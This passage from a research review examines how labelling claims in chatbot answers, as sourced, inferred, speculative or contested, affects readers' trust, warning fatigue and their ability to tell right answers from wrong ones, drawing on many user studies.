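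**Marking only sourced claims.** Chatbots with citations already do something close to this. A missing label should lower a reader's belief in the claim. Suppose again that 70% of claims are true, and that the checker labels 60% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones "sourced". Then about 97% of the labelled claims are true, compared with about half of the unlabelled ones. A reader who ignores the missing label will trust the unlabelled claims too much, while one who takes it to mean "false" will reject many true claims, including sound calculations such as Acme's 10%.

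There is some evidence that readers take marked facts as a sign that the rest of the answer is correct. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight the facts in their reasoning that came from the user's question. The highlights helped people who were short of time recognise right answers, but when an answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make people think it was right. A likely reason is that a model can quote every fact correctly and still combine them incorrectly. If Acme's two revenue figures are both marked "sourced", a reader may not notice that the model has divided by the wrong one.

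If every claim has a label, readers don't have to guess what a missing label means. This requires a "not checked" label for claims that the checker skipped or couldn't resolve, because otherwise those claims would have either no label or an unjustified one. Full labelling also distinguishes the quotation from the calculation in the Acme answer, which neither of the partial schemes does reliably. The main drawbacks are a more crowded page and the risk that readers stop noticing the labels.

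Full labelling doesn't protect readers from the checker's mistakes. If the checker misses a false claim, a warning-only scheme would leave it unlabelled, and a full scheme would probably label it "sourced" by mistake. The "TRUE" stamps and the missing stamps had effects of similar size on sharing, so it's not clear that the unlabelled claim would do less harm.

One way to use fewer labels would be to leave sourced claims unlabeled and label everything else, including claims that nobody checked. Many readers already assume that an unlabeled claim has been checked and sourced, and under this scheme they would be right, except where the checker made an error. But most of the labels would be cautions, which could make a good answer look bad.

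### Full and partial highlighting in the IBM studies

Two studies of IBM employees compared marking all of an AI answer with marking only part of it. In the earlier study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024), 104 employees saw an answer about Beyoncé's films next to a Wikipedia passage that they were to treat as accurate. About half of the answer was wrong; for example, it called the comedy *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a documentary.

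Participants rated the answer without marks, then with several kinds of marks. One kind coloured every part of the answer on a scale from red to green, according to how well that part matched the passage. Another coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5 out of 1, and a third added numerical scores to every part. Each kind had two versions, one marking whole phrases and the other marking single words or terms.

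*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment again and adds a new one, in which another 104 employees saw an answer to either a medical or a human resources question. The table gives the average ratings for phrase-level colouring on seven-point scales. "Ease" is how easy participants found it to tell whether the answer was accurate.

| | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease, first experiment | Ease, second experiment |
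|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |

Fully colouring phrases and colouring only the doubtful ones both reliably raised trust in the AI. In the first experiment, the difference between the two could have been chance. In the second, the style of marking affected trust. Across the phrase and word versions, trust averaged highest with full colouring, at 3.50, compared with 3.28 when only the doubtful parts were coloured. Full colouring of phrases was also the most popular design in both experiments. It made accuracy easier to judge in the first experiment, but the gain in the second was too small to be reliable.

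Labelling everything worked less well at the level of single words. In the second experiment, participants found an answer harder to check when every word or term had a colour than when none did, which is another reason to label whole claims. The answers in that experiment had 17 or 39 terms, compared with 10 in the first.

Higher trust isn't clearly a good result when much of the answer is wrong. Do and colleagues argue that the marks helped people reach an appropriate level of trust, because those who had first rated the answer as accurate lost trust and those who had rated it as inaccurate gained some. But the group that lost trust had only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second. People who give an unusually high or low rating also tend to give a more moderate one next time, so some of this change would probably have happened without any marks.

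Partial colouring also hides differences that full colouring shows. With a threshold of 0.5, a phrase that scores 0.55 looks the same as one that scores 1. The studies can't show whether this misled anyone, because participants rated the AI and the answer as a whole, not how much they believed each phrase. Participants also had the correct passage in front of them, and the colours were designed to reflect the actual errors. The studies are therefore evidence that people like and trust full colouring, but they don't show that it prevents the implied truth effect.

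### Whether anyone has measured the effect inside one answer

No experiment seems to have directly measured the implied truth effect inside a single AI answer. Warren and colleagues put one mark on a whole answer, so no answer contained both marked and unmarked claims. The headline experiments measured the effect across separate news stories.

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, came closest to testing what readers conclude about unlabeled claims. They had 148 IBM employees read four AI-written biographies each and judge whether one related statement per biography was correct. On average, 43% of the claims in a biography were wrong. One group saw plain text, another saw the wrong claims highlighted in orange, and another saw the right claims highlighted in blue. For the remaining groups, the researchers had removed the wrong claims or made them vaguer.

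People judged 78% of statements correctly with plain text, 66% with orange highlights and 78% with blue ones. The researchers didn't find a reliable difference between any two of these groups, which had only 27 to 30 people each. The groups also didn't differ reliably in how many correct statements they rejected. People who saw orange highlights should have rejected fewer if the highlights had made them believe the unmarked claims more.

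This is weak evidence against a large effect, and it leaves out the most important case, which is errors that the highlights miss. The highlights were based on human fact-checks and covered every claim those checks found wrong, so there were no missed errors for readers to believe. Participants could also look up the answer on the person's Wikipedia page.

A direct test would use an answer with several wrong claims and randomly choose which of them get a caution label. Participants would rate how much they believe each claim, and researchers would compare belief in each unlabelled error with belief in the same error in an answer without labels. Another group would see a label on every claim, including "not checked", to test whether full labelling removes the effect as the "TRUE" stamps did for headlines. The test should also vary how many errors the checker misses, since that determines how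 much misplaced belief the missing labels can create.

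## What happens when readers see labels often

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session and tested people who were new to the labels. Someone who uses a labelled chatbot every day would see thousands of labels in a year. Researchers have studied warning fatigue, a decline in attention to warnings after repeated exposure, in web browsers, phones and hospitals. Their findings suggest that three effects occur together: people stop noticing a warning that always looks the same (habituation), discount warnings that are often wrong, and overlook an important warning among many unimportant ones. A remedy for one problem may not help with another. For example, changing a warning's colour can win back attention, but it doesn't make the warning more accurate.

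### Habituation

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days, showing them 40 security warnings four times a day. People's eyes came to rest on each warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Their attention recovered overnight, but only partly.

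Vance and colleagues then tested whether people also became less cautious. For 15 weekdays, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones, using an app store the researchers had built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students were supposed to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and they had passed a quiz on this rule.

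At first, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%. The other students saw warnings that kept changing in appearance, sometimes with an animation, and still refused 76%.

That is a steep decline for people who knew the rule and saw fewer than five warnings a day. Habituation may not be the only cause, because only 37% of the warnings listed a risky permission, so students were also learning that most warnings didn't matter. But both groups could learn this, so the 21-point gap between them probably reflects habituation.

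People don't always tire of repeated warnings. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues followed six new reminders in the patient records of a network of New York clinics, each for at least six months. They found no general decline in how often the 46 clinicians accepted the reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one reminder, which was about flu vaccines for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then.

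Ancker and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. One possible reason is that the New York clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year, so even a new one may have seemed familiar. If so, users could respond less to a new chatbot label from the start when it looks like notices they already ignore.

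### False alarms

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded how often Chrome and Firefox users ignored security warnings and continued to the website, using data from 25.4 million warnings in 2013. Users ignored only 7% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and phishing (websites that trick people into giving away passwords), depending on the browser and the type of threat. Nearly all of these warnings were correct. But users ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about security certificates, which browsers use to verify a website's identity. Certificate warnings are often false alarms caused by mistakes in setting up a harmless website.

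This fits the idea that people heed warnings they have reason to believe, but false alarms can't explain the whole difference. Firefox users ignored only 33% of certificate warnings, and one reason is that Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a website, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Suppose someone leaves one website after a warning but visits another nine times despite its warning. They would have ignored one of two warnings in Firefox, but nine of ten in Chrome. The data are totals for all users, so they don't show whether individuals trusted a warning less over time.

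Some evidence of change over time comes from hospitals. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before their hospital removed the irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. Some of this drop would have happened even if the pharmacists' behaviour hadn't changed, because removing alerts that people nearly always override lowers the average. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitoring, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient getting worse, and sometimes to switch them off.

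### The arithmetic of rare errors

Even a fairly accurate labeller will produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose an answer has 40 claims, two of them wrong, and the labeller puts a caution label on 80% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones. On average, it flags 1.6 of the wrong claims and 3.8 of the 38 right ones, so only about 30% of its flags are correct.

In general, if *w* is the share of claims that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong claims that the labeller flags and *f* the share of right claims that it flags, the share of flags that are deserved is

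*ws* / [*ws* + (1 − *w*)*f*].

The table shows what happens as the model makes fewer errors but the labeller stays the same. The last column gives the value of *f* at which half the flags would be correct.

| Wrong claims per 40 | Deserved flags | False flags | Share of flags deserved | *f* needed for half to be deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 67% | 20% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 47% | 8.9% |
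| 2 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 30% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 17% | 2.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 7% | 0.8% |

When errors fall from two per answer to 0.4, the number of flags falls only from 5.4 to about 4.3, and more than nine in ten of those flags are now false. To keep half the flags correct, the labeller has to cut its false flags about as fast as the model cuts its errors. A labeller built on the same technology may well improve too, but the remaining errors will probably be the subtle ones, which are also harder for the labeller to catch.

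The flags are still useful to a patient reader. With two errors in 40 claims, a flagged claim is about six times as likely to be wrong as the average claim. A reader who checks the 5.4 flagged claims finds 1.6 errors on average, but would have to check 32 claims picked at random to find as many.

Most readers won't check every flag. Ancker and colleagues suggest that people may respond to an alert about as often as they expect it to be useful. If readers check only 30% of flags because 30% are correct, they will find about half an error per answer, instead of the 1.6 they would find by checking every flag.

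Even a correct caution label can feel like a false alarm. A reader who looks up several claims correctly labelled "speculative" and finds that they all hold up may conclude that the label can be ignored. Readers may therefore lose patience with the labels faster than the labeller's error rate would suggest.

### Too many marks at once

Ancker and colleagues also measured how the number of reminders affects clinicians' responses, using the records of 112 clinicians from 2010 to 2013. Each additional reminder per patient visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that a clinician would accept any one of them. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so a heavy workload alone doesn't explain these results.

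If the 30% figure held within a single visit, adding a fourth or fifth reminder would reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician accepts 40% of reminders when there is one per visit. With three, the clinician would accept about 20% of them, or 0.59 per visit. With five, the clinician would accept about 10%, or 0.48 per visit.

The study compared clinicians with one another, so it can't prove that extra reminders caused the drop. Ancker and colleagues mention an influential review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share that people override. But they also cite a randomised trial of public health messages, in which each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. The trial is better evidence of causation, though it measured memory instead of action.

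Labelling every claim would put 40 labels on a 40-claim answer. Most would probably be "sourced" labels, which require no action from the reader, so each may distract less than a hospital reminder. Readers could still miss the few caution labels among them. The system could keep every label but show "sourced" in small grey text and make the caution labels more prominent.

### Standing notices and disclaimers

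Readers are especially likely to tune out a standing notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", because it never changes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how people handle AI errors and concluded that general warnings had the "weakest and most mixed effects". Information about where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence is limited.

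Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After students chose one diagnosis, they read an argument for the other, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without it. But they gave the AI's advice only about half the weight that people usually give to advice in such experiments, so a warning could reduce that weight only a little further. Because both diagnoses were plausible, the trial also doesn't show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice.

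A standing notice did help in part of an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the experiment, 400 people answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, first alone and then with AI advice. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, this group was better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, although their final answers weren't reliably more accurate. The reminder didn't have this benefit for the jar estimates.

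Half the participants finished in under ten minutes, and nobody saw the reminder more than four times. Bo and colleagues expect the effect to fade with longer use and suggest such notices may work best for new or occasional users. The wording may also have helped, because the reminder didn't just warn people that the AI could be wrong but told them to verify the advice and adapt it to their problem.

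Disclaimers on medical information haven't been shown to do better. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages about medicine, finance and AI. The medical disclaimer described the passage as general information, not medical advice. People trusted the medical passages most, and the position of the disclaimers made no reliable difference to their perceived influence.

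But people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the bold version, so the measure is doubtful. Todkar attributes the weak response to people having learned to ignore such notices, but a single session can't establish that. One participant's comment suggests a different problem, that the AI disclaimer increased their confidence in the information by making the system seem aware of its limits.

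These experiments measured immediate reactions, so the evidence for fatigue with chatbot labels still comes from research in other fields. Blanchard and colleagues say that field studies of how people handle chatbot errors are rare. A company with a labelled chatbot could look for fatigue in its own logs by comparing how often users open the source behind a caution label in their first week and in their tenth.

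### Remedies

The hospital evidence favours removing labels that rarely help. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* projects that refining 14 kinds of alert and switching off four would eliminate 32% of irrelevant alerts. Repeated labels are the easiest to cut. If a chatbot mentions the same forecast three times in a conversation, one "speculative" label may be enough. A system could also rank claims by how much they need checking, as U-Lens does, and label only the top few. However, readers may then trust unlabelled claims more than they should.

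A system could show fewer flags by labeling only high-stakes claims. If those make up a quarter of the 40 claims, the average number of flags falls from 5.4 to about 1.4. The share of flags that are deserved stays at 30% unless errors are more common among high-stakes claims, but each check protects the reader from a more serious mistake. The system also has to identify which claims matter to the reader, which is easy for a drug dose but harder for a museum's closing day. Hospitals have tried a similar approach, with stronger alerts for greater dangers, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports only single-site studies showing that it is feasible.

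*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to alerts that didn't. Interruptions might therefore suit a few dangerous claims in a chatbot's answers, but interrupting users for every guess would be very annoying.

**Varying the appearance** of warnings has the best evidence over several weeks, from the app experiment, but it suits evidence labels poorly. Readers need "contested" to look the same each time to recognise it, and text that wobbles or zooms is hard to read. Varying the words is more practical. Short descriptions of a claim's basis, such as "no source for this date" or "two studies disagree", do this naturally because they tell readers something new each time, while "speculative" soon becomes familiar. Few readers would open a separate explanation, since Chrome users clicked "Help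 me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings. Varied wording still won't help much if most of the flags are false, because it draws readers back to warnings they had good reason to ignore.

**An adjustable threshold.** A labeller can be set to require more or less evidence of a problem before it flags a claim. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of hospital alerts, recommends a higher threshold but doesn't test one. The table uses invented accuracy figures to show the trade-off between false alarms and missed errors for the 40-claim answer with two errors.

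| Threshold | Wrong claims flagged | Right claims flagged | Flags per answer | Share deserved | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 2.0 | 61% | 0.8 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 5.4 | 30% | 0.4 |
| Low | 95% | 30% | 13.3 | 14% | 0.1 |

A high threshold is probably best for everyday questions, because readers are more likely to keep checking flags that are usually right. Someone checking a drug dose might reasonably accept 13 flags to avoid missing an error. Most readers will probably keep the default setting even if they can change it. When Firefox users opened the window for overriding a certificate warning, only 21% unticked the option to remember their decision. The system should therefore lower the threshold automatically for questions on subjects like medicine, and let readers change it.

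## Whether labels help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones

A reader can notice a label, understand it, open the source behind it and still give the wrong answer. The best measure of whether labels improve decisions is therefore discernment, the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

People would give some of the same answers as the AI even without seeing them, so how often they agree with it overstates how much they rely on it. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people who saw the AI's answers matched them 81% of the time, while people who never saw them did so 58% of the time. The most informative comparisons are between groups that saw the same answers with different labels.

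### Marks on words, reasoning steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed marks lead to better decisions. Their 192 participants, mostly graduates and none of them medical workers, each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. All saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and half were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search Google before deciding.

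One group of 48 saw no uncertainty marks, and each of the others saw one kind:

- **Whole answer:** a red bar showed the model's own estimate of its uncertainty.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage.
- **Words:** red shading grew darker as the model's probability for a word fell.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Final answers correct |
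|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

Marking words as uncertain raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, the only reliable change in agreement. Acceptance rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so people became no better or worse at telling them apart. The increase is odd because the marks signal doubt. One possible reason is that a fluent model gives most words a high probability, so most of a wrong answer stays unshaded and looks safe.

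The paper gives two different rates for acceptance of wrong answers without marks, 51.7% in its text, as above, and 47.2% in one of its tables. According to that table's figures, all three kinds of mark lowered discernment. Neither set of figures shows that any of them improved it.

The experiment found no reliable differences in final accuracy, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. By a standard calculation, detecting a five-point change would take roughly 430 people per group, if each person's answers are as similar to one another as the researchers assumed when planning the study.

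When people saw marks on reasoning steps, the modelled rate of clicking on links fell from 56% to 32%, and the rate of web searches fell from 34% to 25%. People who saw the marks didn't agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. They may have studied the diagram instead of looking elsewhere. One participant who didn't check explained that the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

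The size of the drop in clicks is less certain than its direction. For the group with marked steps, the click rates are 11.8% on right answers and 20.4% on wrong ones in the text, but 20.2% and 36.6% in the table. Modelled click rates can also be far from the raw ones. In the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, the modelled rates were 3% to 7%, although participants had clicked on 31% to 35% of answers.

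Less checking had little visible effect on accuracy, perhaps because these questions were so difficult to check. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and feeling very confident, yet got only half of them right. The same drop in checking could do more harm where users could verify an answer with one click. The three designs also differed in how they calculated and displayed uncertainty, so the level of detail may not have caused the differences in results.

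### Hedges that prompt people to search

Kim, Liao and colleagues used eight medical questions from the same collection, with answers based on the 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot search engine. Half the answers were wrong. Some of the 404 participants saw half their answers begin with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and others saw an impersonal version such as "It's unclear, but". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

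People who saw first-person hedges got 73% of questions right, compared with 64% for people who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges got 68% right, which was not a reliable gain over seeing none. People who answered without the AI got 74% right, so they did at least as well as any group that used it.

The hedges probably helped by prompting people to search the internet themselves. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Searching worked fairly well on the questions that the AI got wrong. People without the AI, nearly all of whom searched, were right on these questions 65% of the time, compared with 33% for people whose AI answers were never hedged.

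An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15 points and of right answers by 12, while a first-person hedge lowered them by 8 and 3. When half the answers are wrong, both kinds of hedge increase correct decisions. If the AI were right 80% of the time and the effects stayed the same, adding impersonal hedges at random would reduce correct decisions on the hedged answers by about 6 points, and adding first-person ones would reduce them by nearly 1. So a company can't conclude from this experiment that its chatbot should hedge more often.

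First-person hedges may also have made people warier of answers without hedges. People who saw first-person hedges on some answers rejected 44% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 33% among people who never saw a hedge. This is the opposite of the implied truth effect, but it comes from an exploratory analysis and concerns separate answers rather than claims within one answer. Impersonal hedges showed no such benefit.

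Participants more often took the impersonal hedge to mean that the question was hard or the information conflicting, and the first-person hedge to mean that the system had reached its limits. A "contested" label should convey the first meaning. First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

### Why a calibrated score may not improve decisions

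Labels that track the AI's accuracy should work better than random ones, but they may still leave decisions unchanged. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000. A program was right in 75% of the cases, while participants were right in 65% without its help. Some participants saw a well-calibrated score that gave the number of times out of ten the program was right about similar people.

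As intended, people followed the program more when its confidence score was above 80%, but their final predictions were no more accurate. When confidence was high, people usually agreed with the program already, and when it was low, their own predictions were no better than the program's.

Even when a program's confidence scores are accurate, a reader who overrules it whenever the score is low can make more mistakes. This would happen if, for example, the program were right on 60% of its low-confidence cases and the reader working alone would be right on only 55%. Steyvers and colleagues found something similar with language models. People could correctly doubt a model's answer without having a better one.

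Other people ignore good advice. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that the AI had been correct about 76% of the time, but after seeing its predictions they were right in only 50% of cases. With explanations, accuracy was 49%, although people had become more confident. Those who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting one from the AI. A "sourced" label might help such readers if it persuaded them to take a sound claim seriously.

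### Sources, explanations and visible contradictions

AI answers usually come with an explanation, and often with links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of each, separately and together. Each of 308 people answered eight hard factual questions with the help of an AI that was right on half of them. The table shows how often they gave the AI's answer as their own.

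| AI response contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points | 52.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points | 51.5% |

Discernment was negative at first because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a trial run, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Sources raised discernment by 16 points, as people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Explanations made people accept more of both, and adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

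Participants clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where sources were available, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. When people clicked, 60% of their final answers were right, compared with 49% when they didn't. More careful people may have clicked more often, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Some participants also rejected answers just because they had no sources, which is a poor rule because a sound inference can be right without one.

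All the links were real, relevant to the question and mostly accurate. Li and Aral found that a bad reference produced about as much trust as a good one, so this benefit probably depends on the quality of the citations.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%, compared with 83% when it was consistent). One wrong answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. But only three explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those questions may just have been easier.

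The Brazil example suggests that an "inferred" label should display the premises so that readers can check the inference. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tests something close to this, using citations that open a window showing the analysis behind a claim about data. In one experiment, people rated correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than with no explanation or with the program code. The citations moved ratings in the right direction for both kinds of claim, though people were rating accuracy rather than making decisions.

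### A verdict of support compared with the text itself

Readers may accept a "sourced" label without looking at the text behind it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared an AI's verdict with the text itself in an experiment with 162 people. Participants checked 15 details, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong.

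One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw another AI's assessment of the answer. In the table, the shares of right and wrong answers accepted are estimates based on the overall acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Support shown | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly |
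|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% | 86% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% | 83% |
| AI assessment | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% | 81% |

Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, but people with the AI's assessment were clearly worse at catching errors. Their discernment was about 39 points, compared with 65 for each of the other groups. The paragraphs saved time without lowering discernment, though they made people reject a few more right answers.

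Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer. It still objected to some wrong answers, but defended others. The result shows the effect a biased checker can have, and a strict one might have helped. Participants didn't detect the bias, and trusted the AI's assessment about as much as they trusted the article or the paragraphs.

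The harm would be easy to miss in a more accurate system. If people behaved as they did in this study but more than about 82% of the answers were right, those with the AI assessment would judge more answers correctly than those with the full article, even though they would still accept 60% of the wrong answers. A company that tracked only overall accuracy could mistake a lenient "sourced" label for an improvement.

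Irons and colleagues excluded people who rarely opened the supporting material, so their experiment shows how well readers judge answers after opening it. Many chatbot users wouldn't open it.

### Readers who have no way to check

Readers sometimes have only the explanation to judge an answer by. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates eight very hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. The participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation, which was either the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

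When people saw only the answer, they accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, a gap (discernment) of about six points. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers to 74% and of wrong ones to 58%. The two-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 47%, for a discernment of about 21 points.

In Palod and colleagues' study, raw reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided argument did, with discernment of 21 points for both. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and slightly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided argument really helped. The paper's title is also misleading, because false trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest, at 47%, when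 people saw no explanation. The groups were so small that even the gap in accuracy between the best and worst, nearly seven points, could be due to chance.

The two-sided argument is still worth testing further because it resembles a "contested" label with the cases for and against attached. The system argued against every answer, though, including the right ones, so its objections didn't mean that anyone disagreed. A chatbot could offer such objections to help users scrutinize an answer, but calling the claims "contested" on that basis would be false balance.

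Readers were poor judges of what helped them. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the raw reasoning 57% of the time. When they found the raw reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with accepting 36% and judging 67% correctly when they didn't.

### Task difficulty, label quality and the reader's knowledge

For easy questions about short facts, such as a location, the three kinds of support that Irons and colleagues compared made no reliable difference to accuracy. For harder questions that called for lists or summaries, people who saw the AI's assessment were less accurate than people who saw the full article. People who saw three paragraphs may also have been less accurate than those with the full article, but that difference was not reliable. A label that says only that a claim is supported is riskiest when the claim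 draws on a whole report, such as the claim that Acme is doing well. Readers will also want a label most for these claims.

The clearest success for marks on doubtful information comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), in which people researched products with an AI search tool. With coloured highlights based on confidence, people spotted wrong information substantially more often and made more accurate decisions. By contrast, Bo and colleagues found that highlighting uncertain words changed reliance less than a disclaimer or withholding the direct answer did. A doubtful product detail gives the reader something specific to question, but a word in a logic argument may be marked as doubtful only because the model could have phrased the sentence another way.

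Even good marks may bring only small gains when most claims are right. Let *p* be the share of claims that are right. A checker puts a caution label on a share *s* of the wrong claims and *f* of the right ones. If a label lowers acceptance of a wrong claim by *y* points and of a right claim by *x* points, the share of claims judged correctly changes by

(1 − *p*)*sy* − *pfx*.

The earlier checker labels 80% of wrong claims and 20% of right ones, in answers where 21% of claims are wrong. If its labels had the same effect as the impersonal hedges (*y* = 15.2, *x* = 11.7), the share of claims readers judge correctly would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points. A perfect checker would raise it by 3.2 points, and better labelling can't add more than that if readers still accept most of the wrong claims it marks. This calculation leaves out any effect on unlabelled claims. Even a small gain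 in accuracy can matter a great deal if the errors are dangerous.

Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar each problem was. When participants said they knew the answer, they judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation and 62% with an explanation that gave arguments on both sides. Accuracy was higher with the two-sided explanation than with none when participants thought they could solve the problem given more time (64% versus 47%) and when they had no idea how to solve it (57% versus 47%). These subgroups are small, but it makes sense that arguments on both sides would distract an expert and help someone who knows enough to weigh them.

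People's own knowledge is useful only if it covers what the AI gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues told some participants that they could see a person's marital status and the program couldn't, but this made no reliable difference to the accuracy of their final predictions. A good source can partly make up for missing knowledge. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people had evidence passages to consult, and explanations did not increase overreliance.

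### The four labels have not been tested together

Searches of preprints from mid-2025 onward found no experiment that put the labels "sourced", "inferred", "speculative" and "contested" on the claims in an AI answer and measured what readers decided. One may exist elsewhere, for instance inside a company.

*PaperTrail* (2026), one of the closest studies to this question, describes an interface that links the claims in an AI's answers about research papers to evidence. The 26 participants used both this interface and a plainer one. They trusted the AI less when they saw the evidence links, but there was no reliable change in how much they relied on it. Some may have distrusted the model but trusted the interface, and several had too little time to edit much. A test of the four labels that used only a trust questionnaire could therefore report success even if the labels didn't change people's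 decisions.

Measuring decisions is harder for two of the labels. Readers can be right or wrong about Acme's revenue or its growth, but nobody knows yet whether the forecast will come true. Researchers could ask readers for a probability and, once the result is in, score it by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the forecast comes true, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a reader who says 70% would score 0.09 if revenue grows and 0.49 if it doesn't. The accounting dispute may never have an agreed answer, so researchers could instead record whether readers look at the case for each side before they act.

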